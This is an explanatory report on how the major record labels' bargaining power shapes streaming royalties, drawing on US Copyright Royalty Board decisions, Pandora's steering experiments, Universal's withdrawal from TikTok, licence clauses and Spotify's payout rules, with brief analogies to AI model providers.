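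SoundExchange argued that the judges should not correct for any of this. The law refers to willing buyers and sellers and doesn't mention "effective competition", a term that Congress had spelled out in a cable television law when it wanted that standard. SoundExchange added that nobody could say where effective competition begins. The judges replied that the law requires them to base their decision on "competitive" information, among other things, and that under earlier rulings, it required a reasonably competitive market. They accepted that there was no sharp line, since competition is a matter of degree.

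It objected on economic grounds that piracy and free alternatives such as YouTube kept on-demand fees down, and that hard bargaining between labels and services was a sign of competition. The judges agreed that, in theory, piracy would push fees down, but no witness had shown that it cancelled out the majors' power. On bargaining, Rubinfeld conceded that monopolists also negotiate with their customers.

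SoundExchange also pointed out that, in an unregulated market, a major could threaten to withdraw all its music from a service that played less of it. Strickler, one of the judges who wrote the decision, explains in *Identifying an “Effectively Competitive” Market* (2025) why this didn't persuade them. Such a threat works only because the service needs every major, and the judges were trying to keep that power out of the rate. They compared it to the power of a landowner who can hold out for an inflated price because a public project needs every plot.

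The judges cut SoundExchange's proposed subscription rate by 12%, to $0.0022 per play, and set a rate of $0.0017 for ad-funded services. They based the 12% on evidence from internet radio, where services had negotiated lower rates in return for playing more of a label's music, so it doesn't measure how much Spotify overpays. The judges made no deduction for the majors' size, because they had seen no evidence that any major had gained its individual market power improperly. They objected only to the extra power that comes from several companies all being must-haves.

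A federal appeals court upheld the rates in every respect in 2018. Srinivasan (2018), writing for the court in *SoundExchange, Inc. v. Copyright Royalty Board and Librarian of Congress*, said its review was "particularly deferential" because the subject was technical. The court found the Board's reasoning lawful and adequately explained, but it did not independently determine whether the economics was right. According to Strickler, the Board has applied the same standard in every rate decision since.

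### When Universal left TikTok

On February 1, 2024, Universal withdrew its recordings from TikTok after the two companies failed to agree on a new licence. Videos that used the music went silent. Universal said that TikTok had offered only a fraction of what comparable platforms paid, and TikTok accused Universal of greed, as EMARKETER's *Universal Music Group is pulling its catalog from TikTok* reported. The dispute is a rare example of a major carrying out a threat to withdraw its recordings.

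Universal's withdrawal of its music from TikTok affected more than a third of the songs on Billboard's TikTok Top 50 chart, according to Third Bridge Creative's *UMG's Dispute with TikTok* (2024). Universal withdrew roughly three million recordings and about four million songs it controlled as a publisher. Together these made up about 30% of popular music on the platform in the US and UK, and less elsewhere, according to a TikTok spokesperson quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Over 38% of music on TikTok is ‘modified’*.

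Evidence of the damage to TikTok is thin. CivicScience's *TikTok Users Split on Loss of Universal Music Library* describes a poll from the first few days after the removal, in which a slim majority of users said it had no impact on them. The others were closely split between being more and less likely to use the app. Users' stated intentions in the first week are weak evidence of what they would have done after a year, but there was no sign of a mass departure.

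The evidence about Universal's side is much better. In *The Value of Silence*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used Sony's and Warner's music, which stayed on TikTok, to estimate how much people would have played Universal's music if it had stayed too. They followed about 236,000 tracks on Spotify and YouTube from October 2023 to April 2024. On average, the removal had no significant effect on how much people played Universal's music.

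The average combines two opposite effects. Universal tracks that had been on TikTok gained 2% to 3%, which suggests that hearing clips there had partly replaced playing the songs elsewhere. Tracks that had never been on TikTok lost 1% to 3%, mostly because users no longer discovered the artists through their other songs on the app. The tracks that gained had a median of 2,353 Spotify streams a day, compared with 82 for the others.

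Winkler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Social Media on Music Demand*, also found a gain of 2% to 3% for affected songs, using data on about half of US streaming and 94% of German streaming. A working paper by Bairathi and others (2024) found a loss instead. Cheng and colleagues tried several other methods, including some closer to Bairathi's, and still found no loss for tracks that had been on TikTok. The direction of the effect is therefore somewhat uncertain, but both studies that found gains put them at only a few percent.

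Cheng and colleagues estimate that staying off TikTok would have earned Universal an extra $317 million a year from Spotify alone, well above the roughly $111 million that TikTok had been paying. The Spotify estimate looks too high. MIDiA put Universal's recorded-music revenue at $10.5 billion in 2024, and 3% of that is $315 million, so nearly all of Universal's recorded-music revenue would have to come from Spotify. If Spotify provided a third of it, a 2% to 3% rise in Spotify revenue would be worth $70 million to $105 million. Song royalties and gains on other streaming services would add to this, but it isn't clear that Universal would have made more money by staying off TikTok permanently.

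TikTok and Universal announced a new agreement on May 1, 2024, three months after Universal's music began to be removed from the app. Universal said the deal would improve pay for its artists and songwriters. Cheng and colleagues see this as consistent with their finding that TikTok had been underpaying, but TikTok may have agreed simply because it wanted the hits back.

Universal's three-month withdrawal from TikTok supports the UK regulator's argument that a major can pull its music from one outlet without losing much listening elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that an outlet can't operate without a major's music. TikTok isn't a full-catalogue service, and its users can't stream a particular track on demand as they would on Spotify. Someone making a dance video can usually replace a Drake song with another, but someone who opens Spotify to hear Drake will notice that he is missing. Universal's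 music was valuable to TikTok but not strictly a must-have, because TikTok could operate without it.

### What this kind of power requires

Sellers can push the total price above the monopoly level only if their customer needs all of them at once. Having only a few sellers isn't enough, and heavy dependence on one of them creates a different problem, an ordinary monopoly.

A customer needs all its suppliers if its product would fail whichever one withdrew. Those suppliers then have the power that the majors have over a full-catalogue streaming service. If the product could carry on with any one supplier alone, the suppliers have to compete for the business, and a merger between them is more likely to raise the price than to lower it. The same test works for a toolmaker and its AI providers.

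## How contracts and pay-out formulas divide the money

The majors use their bargaining strength to make more money from their licences with streaming services. Each licence sets the percentage of revenue the record company gets and often restricts how the service treats other companies' music. A separate contract between label and artist sets the artist's share of the money.

### From a subscription to a singer

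Most services use a pro-rata formula, which divides the royalty pool in each country by each rights holder's share of all streams. For one artist signed to a label, the calculation is

payment = revenue × share for recordings × (artist's streams ÷ all streams) × artist's royalty rate

Suppose a service has two subscribers, Ana and Ben, who each pay £10 a month after tax. It keeps £6.40 of the £20, in line with the 32% that UK services kept in 2021. It pays £10.40 for recordings, using the 52% rate that Apple says it pays every label, and the remaining £3.20 for songs. That month Ana plays only a pop star, 900 times, and Ben plays only our singer, 100 times.

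The singer has 10% of the streams, so her label receives £1.04. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, UK artists signed to majors had an average royalty rate of 26.3% in 2021. At that rate, she would receive 27p. If she hasn't yet paid off her advance, the label keeps the 27p and reduces her balance by that amount.

Ben's subscription put £5.20 into the recordings pool, and £4.16 of that went to the label of a pop star he never played. Under a user-centric formula, the service would instead divide each subscriber's money among the artists that person played.

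| Formula | Singer's label receives | Singer's royalty | Pop star's label receives | Pop star's royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | £1.04 | £0.27 | £9.36 | £2.46 |
| User-centric | £5.20 | £1.37 | £5.20 | £1.37 |

Pro rata and user-centric formulas pay out the same total. A user-centric formula favours artists whose fans don't play much music, whether or not those artists are obscure. Real subscribers play many artists, so the differences would be much smaller than in this example. Critics of pro rata told the UK regulator that it directs money towards the most popular music and the music heavy listeners prefer.

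Neither formula sets a price per stream, so if everyone listened twice as much next year for the same subscription, each stream would be worth half as much. The regulator estimated that 12 million UK streams a year earn an artist on a major label about £12,000, or 0.1p per stream. If that is 26.3% of what the label received, the label got about £46,000, or 0.38p per stream.

Pro rata also makes fake listening profitable. At 0.38p per stream, an account that played 1,000 tracks a day would generate about £114 a month from a £10 subscription. Under a user-centric formula, it could not generate more than the £5.20 it had put in.

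### What the majors' licences contain

Ana and Ben's service paid both labels the same percentage. Real services negotiate a separate licence with each label, so percentages can differ. The licences also typically include a minimum fee per subscriber, and sometimes a guaranteed lump sum.

A minimum fee protects the label when a service cuts its price. Suppose a major label has 30% of the streams and a 52% royalty rate, so that each £10 subscriber brings it £1.56 a month. During a half-price offer, its share of revenue would fall to 78p. If the licence sets a minimum of £1.20 per subscriber, the service has to pay that instead.

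A lump sum has much the same effect over the whole licence. If a service guarantees a major £10 million and the major's streams earn only £8 million, the service still owes the other £2 million. The industry sometimes calls this money breakage. It wasn't earned by any particular track, so the pro-rata formula can't determine which artists should share it.

The regulator also found several kinds of clause that majors often get and independents typically don't. One is the most-favoured-nation clause on price, under which a service can't pay another record company a higher rate without offering the major the same. A service that wanted to help a new label by paying it 60% for six months might have to offer a major 60% as well, which would make the help very expensive. Some of these clauses cover only the rates paid to other majors and wouldn't have this effect. The regulator saw no sign that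 Universal used such price clauses in the UK or the European Economic Area. When Universal bought EMI in 2012, it promised the European Commission not to agree to certain most-favoured-nation clauses there.

These clauses are also awkward for a new service. It might agree on 50% with one major and then find that another won't accept less than 54%. If the first major has a price clause, its rate goes up too.

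A marketing most-favoured-nation clause entitles a major to the best promotion that a streaming service gives any record company. Another type of clause forbids the service from favouring a rival's music because it is cheaper. Together, these clauses give a small label little reason to offer a discount in return for promotion, because the service can't treat the label better than the major.

Some licences also require a major's share of the tracks on certain playlists to roughly match its share of streams. This doesn't seem to have kept independents off the playlists that matter most for new artists. In 2021, they had 30% to 45% of the tracks on the services' main cross-genre playlists for new releases, compared with 25% of all streams. The regulator thought these commitments probably worked as a safety net for the majors. Two of the four main services said they had no obligation to promote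 any label's music.

Must-carry clauses require a streaming service to offer a major label's entire catalogue, so the service can't threaten to drop the less popular songs during a negotiation. Universal described these clauses as a "belt and braces" measure with no practical effect on competition. Sony said it negotiated hard for them because it had a duty to its artists to keep their music available.

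A few licences let a major propose new terms if the service signs artists itself and owns more than a set percentage of the music on its platform. If the two sides can't agree, the major can end the licence. A service trying to build its own catalogue would therefore risk losing a major's music long before it could do without that music.

Major and independent labels' licences with streaming services commonly include confidentiality clauses. Artists complained to the regulator that this secrecy stops them from working out what their contracts are worth, although some licences allow labels to give artists limited information. Secrecy can also help a streaming service, because a label can't demand the same concession as a rival if it doesn't know about it.

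### Would removing the clauses help?

The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that removing all these clauses would probably make only a marginal difference. Services would still need every major, and some services said they generally weren't trying to trade promotion for lower rates. A price clause doesn't stop a major from charging less than its rivals, and a major that wanted to do so could waive the clause. If a service signed artists, a major could obstruct it by stalling talks on something else the service wanted, even without a right to reopen the licence.

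The regulator was more cautious about calling the clauses harmless. It had not investigated how far the majors enforced them, but said that binding obligations could affect competition even without being enforced.

Several groups that represent creators disagreed with its conclusion. The Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters, and the Musicians' Union both thought price clauses could help the majors signal to each other that they didn't intend to compete on price. Hipgnosis, an investor in song rights, argued that the clauses and pro-rata payment together gave the majors little reason to compete for listeners. The part about pro-rata payment looks weak, because a major that gains streams under that system also gains revenue.

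One independent label said it had lost artists to majors offering "unrealistic advances", partly funded by advances from streaming services. Better licence terms could plausibly help majors sign artists in this way. Some creators' representatives and one independent record company blamed the price clauses for independents' worse terms, but the regulator couldn't see how a clause that protects a major from being paid less would stop a service from paying an independent the same. The example of the new label suggests that the clauses could still hold down an independent's rate, because the service may refuse to raise it if it would have to raise a major's too. But that only applies when the independent asks for more than the major already gets, and most ask for the same amount.

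Many songwriters argue that song rights earn too little because that suits the majors, according to Complete Music Update, a music-industry news site. The majors own both recording and publishing businesses, but labels often keep most of the income from recordings, while songwriters get most of the income from songs. A major paying the average artist royalty would keep about 74p of £1 in recording income, but less than 50p if the same £1 went to its publishing arm, so the majors have a motive to favour recordings. However, song rights have gained share in the move from physical sales to streaming, and by more than recording rights have. The songwriters could still be right, since the share for song rights might have risen further if different companies had owned the two businesses.

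The regulator's conclusion seems right as long as services need all three majors. If they no longer needed all three, the clauses would matter much more, because services would then try to drop unpopular songs, promote cheaper music and sign their own artists, all of which the clauses restrict.

### The gap in pay per stream

In the UK in 2017, majors earned 31% more per stream than other record companies. The gap narrowed to 25% in 2018, then widened every year, reaching 42% in 2021. The regulator calculated these figures from the streaming services' data and found that majors got higher percentages, larger guarantees, and broader definitions of the revenue that a service has to share. Terms vary by service, and Apple says it gives every label the same headline rate.

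The "other record companies" in the comparison include both large independent labels with international stars and do-it-yourself distributors whose clients mostly have tiny audiences. The regulator noted that the gap for a large independent could be much smaller than the average. Part of the increase in the gap since 2018 might also reflect a growing share of do-it-yourself music in the group, which could widen the gap even if no one's terms got worse.

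A rough check supports this caution. The majors received 73% of recording revenue from the three largest services in 2021. If they earned 42% more per stream, they would have needed only about 66% of streams to reach that share. But their share of streams in chart data was 75%, probably because those data omit many rarely played tracks that the services' own figures include. The 42% gap is therefore partly a gap between hits and rarely played tracks, so it doesn't measure what a successful independent label loses by not being a major.

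### Tracks that earn nothing

Spotify has since changed its formula so that, from April 1, 2024, a track needs at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Changes to Spotify’s royalty model, including the 1,000 annual streams royalty policy* (2024). The track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, so an artist can't qualify by playing her own song on repeat. An example from miz, Germany's music information centre, uses 50 listeners.

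Spotify pays no recording royalties on songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams. Its *Why don't songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) says that the company makes no extra money from this rule, because the royalty pool stays the same size, and that the rule targets tens of millions of tracks that earn an average of $0.02 a month. Together these tracks had been earning about $40 million a year, according to MusicTech's *Spotify demonetises all tracks under 1,000 streams*. Much of this money never reached artists because distributors set minimum withdrawals. Hypebot's *Spotify is now calculating royalties differently. How will it affect you?* lists the minimums as $1 for TuneCore, $2 for DistroKid and $10 for CD Baby.

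The $40 million now goes to the tracks that qualify. Those tracks already had 99.5% of streams, so each gains only about 0.5%. A track that used to earn £1,000 now earns about £1,005. A track with 999 streams loses about £3.80, at the earlier estimate of 0.38p per stream. Most of the gain goes to the majors and larger independents because they have most of the streams.

Spotify proposed the royalty rule, and the head of Believe, a company that distributes independent artists, welcomed it, according to HITS Daily Double's *SPOTIFY LOCKS IN NEW ROYALTY RULES*. VUT, the German association of independent music companies, published a joint statement calling it an arbitrary cut. The Trichordist (2025), a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, pointed out that the rule applies to tracks, not artists. A singer with one hit can therefore lose royalties on the rest of her album. The sums are small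 for any one artist, but the rule establishes that a service can use a recording without paying for it.

Around the same time, Spotify also began charging labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant fake streams, reportedly about $10 per track. Itraised the minimum length for paid recordings of rain, white noise and similar sounds to two minutes, because some uploaders had been cutting them short to collect more royalties, according to a Spotify blog post quoted in Fortune (2023). A listener who plays rain sounds for eight hours generates 960 streams if the tracks last thirty seconds, but 240 if they last two minutes.

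Spotify said the three policies would direct an extra $1 billion to "emerging and professional artists" over five years. The 1,000-stream rule accounts for $40 million a year, or about $200 million in total, so most of the promised money has to come from the measures against noise and fraud.

Universal has promoted a broader version of the same idea under the name "artist-centric" payment. In 2023, it and the French service Deezer introduced a scheme that gives double weight to streams of artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners. The scheme also gives extra weight to songs that listeners actively look for.

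Doubling the weight of popular artists' streams does little to raise their income, because they mostly compete with each other for the same money. In 2020, the top 10% of artists had 98% of UK streams. If all of them qualified for double weight and nobody else did, their share of the money would rise from 98% to about 99%, while the other 90% of artists would lose almost half of their income. Such a scheme would take much of the money that goes to noise recordings and hobbyists but add little to what professional musicians earn.

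### New licences and old shares

In January 2025, Universal and Spotify announced a multi-year agreement covering both recordings and songs, including a direct licence with Universal's publishing arm. The companies didn't disclose its value, according to Fortune (2025). They promised new subscription tiers and bundles of music with other material.

Bundling music with other products can reduce royalties because the rights holders' percentage applies to less of the revenue. Spotify's US Premium subscription includes audiobooks, and under the default US rates for songs, Spotify can attribute part of the price to the books. A song-rights holder entitled to 15% of a £10 subscription would receive £1.50, but only £1.05 if £3 of the price were attributed to books. A US court ruled that Premium qualifies as a bundle, and on September 1, 2026 a judge declined to allow an early appeal, as Insider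 Monkey's *Spotify (SPOT) Won a Bundling Fight* (2026) reported.

A publisher with a direct licence can negotiate its own rate. Universal's publishing arm would have had little reason to accept less than the default rate, so it probably gained from its deal, but we can't tell how much without knowing the terms. Publishers without a direct deal have to rely on the default rates and the courts.

The 2026 deals concern a tool for making AI covers and remixes of artists' recordings, which Spotify plans to launch in early 2027. Spotify is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool*, 2026). Universal agreed to take part, and Merlin joined in August on behalf of independents (Campos, *Spotify e Merlin fecham acordo para remixes com IA*, 2026). Artists would earn from a new source of revenue, but it isn't clear how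 the money from a remix would be divided. A remix might use one artist's voice and another's song, whereas an ordinary stream has one recording to credit.

The majors have also made money from Spotify as shareholders. Warner sold its whole stake for $504 million when Spotify went public in 2018. Sony sold about half of its shares and gave roughly $250 million of the gain to its artists and the labels it distributes, including artists who still owed the company money. Universal kept its stake, which was 3.1% of Spotify and worth €3.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to BusinessDay. In March 2026, Universal's board authorized the sale of half that stake, according to TheWrap's *Universal Music Group to Sell Half of Its Spotify Stake* (2026).

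Universal sold €403 million ($467 million) of its Spotify shares in the first half of 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) estimates that Universal's artists could receive about $131 million of this, or 28%, which is close to the average royalty rate on streams. No streaming formula required Universal to share the proceeds, but it promised to do so in 2018 at Taylor Swift's request. The UK regulator thought the majors' shareholdings were too small to add much to their bargaining power. This seems right, since Warner has stayed on every major service without them.

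### What lasting terms require

The majors get these terms because services can't refuse them and still offer a full catalogue. Once a service signs, the terms restrict its choices for the length of the licence, even if its bargaining position improves. When the licence ends, the service still can't easily escape the terms, because it needs the same three companies.

Other suppliers can use their bargaining strength to secure lasting terms only if their customers are similarly unable to switch. An AI provider might require a toolmaker to promote its model above all others, but if the toolmaker can move to another provider next month, the requirement secures only about a month of promotion.

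## When a streaming service can shift listening between suppliers

Spotify's subscribers choose most of the songs they hear, so Spotify has to carry whatever they might ask for. An internet radio service such as Pandora chooses the songs itself. Someone who starts a station based on Adele's music doesn't know which song was due next, and probably won't mind if it belongs to Warner instead of Universal. The service can therefore play more music from labels that charge less, a practice economists call steering.

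In 2014 Pandora tested how far it could shift plays between labels before people listened less. It also signed a deal that gave independent labels extra plays in exchange for a lower royalty rate. US judges used the test results and the deal when they set royalties for internet radio. The major labels own the same recordings on Pandora as on Spotify, so comparing the two services helps to show how much of the majors' power depends on whether the service or the listener picks the music.

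### The licence behind internet radio

A statutory licence lets internet radio play any recording at the official rate. This puts internet radio between on-demand services, which have to negotiate, and AM and FM stations, which pay US labels nothing.

The licence prevents a label from withdrawing its catalogue, which would be its strongest response to steering. If Pandora plays fewer Universal songs, Universal earns less. A label can still offer Pandora a private discount, and both sides can fall back on the official rate if talks fail. For Pandora's free service, that rate was $0.0013 per play in 2014 and $0.0014 in 2015, or 25% of revenue if that was higher.

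Steering makes a label's sales more sensitive to its price. Carl Shapiro, Pandora's economist, explained the effect to the Copyright Royalty Board with a standard formula called the Lerner equation:

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ *e*

Here *e* is the percentage of its plays that a label loses when it raises its price by 1%. The cost of a play includes any royalties the label would have earned if the listener had gone elsewhere. If that cost is $0.0010 and *e* is 2, the label's most profitable price is $0.0020. If steering raises *e* to 5, the most profitable price falls to $0.00125.

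### Thirteen weeks on Pandora

*Written Direct Testimony of Stephan McBride* describes the experiments that McBride and his colleagues at Pandora ran from June 4 to September 3, 2014. They randomly assigned listeners to twelve treatment groups, each of which heard either 15% or 30% more or less of one major's music than usual. Each Universal group had 5% of listeners, each Sony group 7% and each Warner group 8%. A control group of 10% heard the normal mix. None of the listeners knew they were in an experiment. Pandora had more than 76 million active listeners a month, so even the smallest groups probably had over three million people.

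The percentages are relative to each major's usual share of plays. Universal normally had 34% of plays on Pandora, so a 30% cut reduced its share to about 24%, and roughly one play in ten went to another supplier's song instead. Pandora's software adjusted the odds of playing each major's songs nightly until the shares reached their targets. The team then compared each group's average hours per registered listener with the control group's.

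| Change in listening hours | 30% less of its music | 15% less | 15% more | 30% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | −0.378% | −0.164% | 0.000% | −0.124% |
| Sony | −0.199% | +0.008% | −0.030% | −0.260% |
| Warner | −0.119% | +0.091% | −0.011% | −0.022% |

Only two of the twelve results, those for 30% less Universal and 30% more Sony, were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The Universal result was the largest, but even that would reduce listening by less than five minutes a month for someone who listens for 20 hours a month. With twelve comparisons, there is a fair chance that at least one will look significant even if steering has no effect. The Universal result remains significant after correcting for this, but the Sony result doesn't.

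Listening didn't change significantly when Pandora played 30% more Universal music or 30% less Sony music, although the Sony result came close, and none of the results for Warner were significant. The judges later described these results too broadly, writing that Pandora couldn't shift Universal or Sony by 30% in either direction without a significant change in listening. Strickler, one of the judges, has since extended this claim to all three majors.

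Pandora's lawyers asked for the experiments, which is a reason to look at them carefully. But the company had run similar ones in 2013 for its own business planning, and the design was good. A software fault stopped the steering for three days in August, but leaving out that week barely changes the results. The method was crude because it took no account of the listener or the station. Pandora could probably have upset listeners less by, for example, not changing how often it played Sony's songs on stations based on a Sony artist.

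Thirteen weeks may be too short to detect listeners' annoyance if it builds slowly. In *Appendix F* to his testimony, Shapiro looked for trends within that period. When Pandora played 15% more of a major's music, the effect on listening didn't grow for Sony or Warner, and it faded for Universal. At 30% more, listening declined over time, though at a slowing rate, and he estimated that the loss would stop growing after about three months.

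Shapiro concluded that Pandora would find it very profitable to steer plays towards any major that gave it the discount independent labels had accepted. The amounts are confidential, but a hypothetical example shows the rough scale. Suppose royalties take half of a service's revenue, and a label with 20% of plays offers a 10% discount in return for 15% more plays. The label's share of plays rises to 23%, so the discount cuts the royalty bill by 2.3%, or 1.15% of revenue. The largest measured loss from playing 15% more of a major was 0.03% of listening. If revenue falls in proportion to listening, the saving is nearly 40 times the loss. Even if the true loss were 0.24%, the upper end of the margin of error, the saving would be almost five times as large.

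### Two deals that traded plays for discounts

Pandora signed a deal with Merlin, the independent labels' negotiator, on June 16, 2014. Pandora promised to play participating labels' music at least a set percentage more often than its software normally would, and in return it paid a lower royalty rate. Merlin's members could keep the official rate by declining to join, so those who accepted presumably expected to gain.

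The exact terms are secret, so Strickler uses made-up numbers to explain the deal. A label normally gets 1,000 plays at $0.0020 each, or $2.00. If it offers a 10% discount in return for 15% more plays, it gets 1,150 plays at $0.0018 each, or $2.07.

| | Without the deal | With the deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label's royalties | $2.00 | $2.07 | +$0.07 |
| Rival labels' royalties for the other 150 plays | $0.30 | $0 | −$0.30 |
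| Service's total cost for the 1,150 plays | $2.30 | $2.07 | −$0.23 |

The service saves $0.23, because it pays $0.0002 less for each of the original 1,000 plays as well as the 150 extra ones. Strickler puts the saving at $0.03 because he applies the discount only to the extra plays. The service's saving and the label's gain both come from the $0.30 that rival labels lose. With a 10% discount, the label needs about 11% more plays to break even.

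Pandora played Merlin's music even more than it had promised. Its chief financial officer said that listeners' complaints about song quality didn't increase. This is useful evidence because Pandora kept playing more of Merlin's music than it had to, even though it was risking its own revenue.

iHeart, which owns radio stations and runs an internet radio service, made a similar deal with Warner. It paid the official rate for the number of Warner plays it would have made anyway, and a much lower rate for any more. This showed that a major, too, would accept a discount in exchange for plays.

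### Can every label win extra plays?

SoundExchange, which represented the labels, objected that steering could help only the first label that signed up. Suppose Universal has 40% of plays, Sony 30%, Warner 20% and an independent 10%. The service can give the independent 50% more plays, which takes it to 15%. It can't offer all four the same increase, because their shares would add up to 150%.

Steering may still work, even though the arithmetic is right. Once the independent has cut its price, the others lose plays until they cut theirs. If all four charge $0.0018, the service has no reason to favour any of them, and their shares return to their starting levels. Every label then earns 10% less, and the service keeps the difference. Shapiro argued that a competitive market might therefore have very little actual steering, because the threat of it would be enough to lower prices. Consistent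 with this, an executive at one of Merlin's labels testified that the decision to join was partly defensive, since Pandora might sign similar deals with others.

SoundExchange also warned of a race to the bottom. The judges disagreed because a service stops steering when it would lose more revenue from unhappy listeners than it saves on royalties, and a label stops cutting its price when the extra plays no longer earn it a profit.

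### From the deals to an official rate

For ad-funded radio, the judges started from the two deals. iHeart proposed $0.0005 per play, based only on the cheap additional Warner plays. SoundExchange compared this to saying that an ice cream costs six cents because a shop sells one for $1 and two for $1.06. The judges agreed that iHeart couldn't have had the cheap plays without paying for the others, so they used the average price of all Warner plays.

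They then combined the Warner average with the Merlin rate to get the rate of $0.0017, weighting the majors at 65% and independents at 35% to match their shares of internet radio plays. For the Merlin rate, they assumed 15% extra plays rather than 30%, because none of the 15% shifts in the experiments had significantly changed listening. They kept the two groups separate because Pandora's chief financial officer accepted that a major would get a better price than Merlin had. The experiments had measured how listeners responded to a different mix of music, and no major had agreed to a price in them.

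SoundExchange's economist, Rubinfeld, reached the proposed $0.0025 for subscription radio by assuming that labels would want the same fraction of the subscription price from radio as from on-demand services. On-demand subscriptions cost about twice as much, so he halved the on-demand royalty. Any excess in that royalty carried over into his figure, which is why the judges took off 12% for steering.

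SoundExchange replied that majors in an unregulated market would block steering. A major could threaten to withdraw its music, insist on a contract that bans steering, or demand a lump sum in advance. The lump sum discourages steering because, if a service has already paid Universal for its usual number of plays, it pays nothing more to play one of those songs but still pays $0.0018 to play a discounted song from another label. The judges disregarded all three tactics because they work only on a service that needs every major.

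The UK regulator thought similar terms in the majors' on-demand licences made only a marginal difference. The dispute over Web IV (the 2016 rate decision) suggests that such terms matter more where a service can shift listening between suppliers.

### Playing less of a major or dropping it

Changing how often Pandora plays Universal is very different from having no Universal songs at all. Even the groups of listeners with the largest cuts still heard 70% of their usual amount. In Web IV, the judges noted that the majors had a larger share of Pandora's most popular songs than of its plays overall, which helps explain why Pandora can steer away from them only to a limited extent. Shapiro declined to say that a radio service could do without a major.

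Pandora later ran what it called label suppression experiments to try to show that it could shift listening away from a major label without losing listeners. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2021), known as Web V, gave them no weight. The judges found SoundExchange's criticism persuasive: people might leave once they found out that a major was missing, and rival services, artists and the press would all have reasons to tell them. Listeners in an experiment that played slightly less Universal music for three months would have had no such warning.

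Radio services therefore probably need all three majors, but they can still bargain over how many plays each one gets. A footnote to Strickler's article separates the value of access to a catalogue from the value of each play. The statutory licence guarantees internet radio services access, so labels compete only for plays. Without the licence, Universal could charge for access, and Pandora would get less protection from steering plays to other labels.

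### Does Spotify have the same power?

In Web V, SoundExchange turned Pandora's earlier argument about steering against the radio services. It said Spotify could now steer listening between labels too, so on-demand royalties were already competitive and needed no deduction. Spotify-controlled playlists had grown from less than 20% of listening on the service in 2015 to about 31% in 2017. The radio services, which had relied on steering in Web IV, now argued that Spotify had little ability to steer.

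They pointed out that subscribers chose the other 69%, and that Spotify's software compiled more than half of the 31% to suit each listener's taste. The second point is weak, since Pandora had also steered listening by adjusting its software. But nobody produced evidence that Spotify let royalty rates influence its recommendations, and SoundExchange's own economist, Jonathan Orszag, accepted that labels weren't offering discounts to compete for places on playlists.

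The judges decided that playlists had not given Spotify enough power to offset that of the majors. Like the UK regulator, Shapiro expected a breakdown in talks to hurt the service far more than the major. He calculated that if Spotify lost Sony's music and had to close within about a year, it would lose about 95% of the present value of its future revenue and profits.

However, Spotify did have some bargaining power. The judges accepted that it had obtained a lower royalty percentage for part of its business, so they reduced SoundExchange's Spotify-based estimate by about 3%, from $0.0033 to $0.0032 per play, instead of by the full 12%. That estimate had only a small weight in the final rate for subscription radio, which was $0.0026 for 2021.

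Spotify may also favour some labels without getting a discount. That could explain why independents did well on UK new-release playlists in 2021, but they may instead release more new music that suits those playlists. Luis Aguiar, Joel Waldfogel and Sarah Waldfogel tested for favouritism in *Playlisting Favorites* (2021), using the ranks Spotify's editors gave songs on New Music Friday playlists in 2017. If the editors treat all labels alike, songs with the same rank should later do about equally well. Independent songs did worse than major-label songs with the same rank, which suggests that the editors had ranked them higher than their later popularity justified.

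The playlist study doesn't show why independent songs ranked higher than their later streams seemed to justify. Spotify might have wanted to depend less on the majors, or its editors might have liked introducing unfamiliar artists. A major's marketing could also have raised its songs' later streams, making equally good independent songs look overrated. Even when independent songs rank high on a new-music playlist, the majors' hits remain on the service, and subscribers can search for them.

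### Selling recommendations at a discount

Discovery Mode, which Spotify announced in 2020, is much closer to the Merlin deal. A label or artist chooses tracks for Spotify to recommend more often in places such as radio and autoplay. Spotify charges no upfront fee but takes 30% of the recording royalties from the plays that those recommendations generate.

A track in Discovery Mode earns 30% less from these plays, so it needs about 43% more of them to break even (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). That may be worthwhile for an unknown singer, especially if new listeners later search for her other songs and those plays earn the full rate. But as with Pandora's labels, the advantage shrinks as more people take part. If every track were in the programme, none would get extra promotion and all would earn 30% less from those recommendations.

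Discovery Mode applies to only some of the listening on Spotify. Autoplay and radio-style stations made up 11% of streams across the main UK services in 2021. If their share on Spotify were the same and every track joined, the discount would reduce Spotify's total recording royalties by only about 3%. Discovery Mode does show that Spotify can get a lower price for plays when it chooses the song, even though it needs the majors' catalogues for the rest of its streams.

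### A larger share for the services

UK rights holders' share of streaming revenue fell from 73% in 2017 to 68% in 2021, so the services' part of a £10 subscription rose by nearly a fifth, from £2.70 to £3.20. The services' growth probably explains more of this change than steering listeners between suppliers, which some services said they generally weren't attempting.

Spotify has since become profitable, even though it needs all three majors. It made an operating loss of €446 million in 2023 and an operating profit of about €1.4 billion in 2024, its first year with a net profit. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after royalties and other direct costs, rose from about 26% to 30%. That margin also includes podcasts and audiobooks, so it doesn't show exactly how rights holders' share of music revenue changed. Much of the higher profit came from lower overheads, after Spotify cut about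 17% of its staff at the end of 2023.

Steering users to a different supplier gives a buyer bargaining power only if those users accept the change and stay. Pandora's listeners mostly did when it switched suppliers for up to about one song in ten, but a Spotify subscriber who searches for a particular song won't accept another. An AI toolmaker would gain similar leverage by moving some requests to a cheaper model if its customers were equally satisfied with the results, even if it still needed the expensive model for harder work.

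## What concentration has meant for artists and listeners

A singer with a laptop can record a song at home and release it on all the main streaming services without a label's approval. Distributors such as DistroKid have little reason to turn her away, since they don't lose money if nobody listens.

The majors' power over streaming services hasn't kept musicians off them. UK listeners streamed about 218,000 artists in a sample month in 2014 and about 424,000 in the same month of 2020, according to government-commissioned research that the Competition and Markets Authority cites. The number of artists with at least a million streams in the month rose from 190 to 1,723, partly because people were streaming much more. But 77% of the artists in the 2020 sample had fewer than 1,000 streams.

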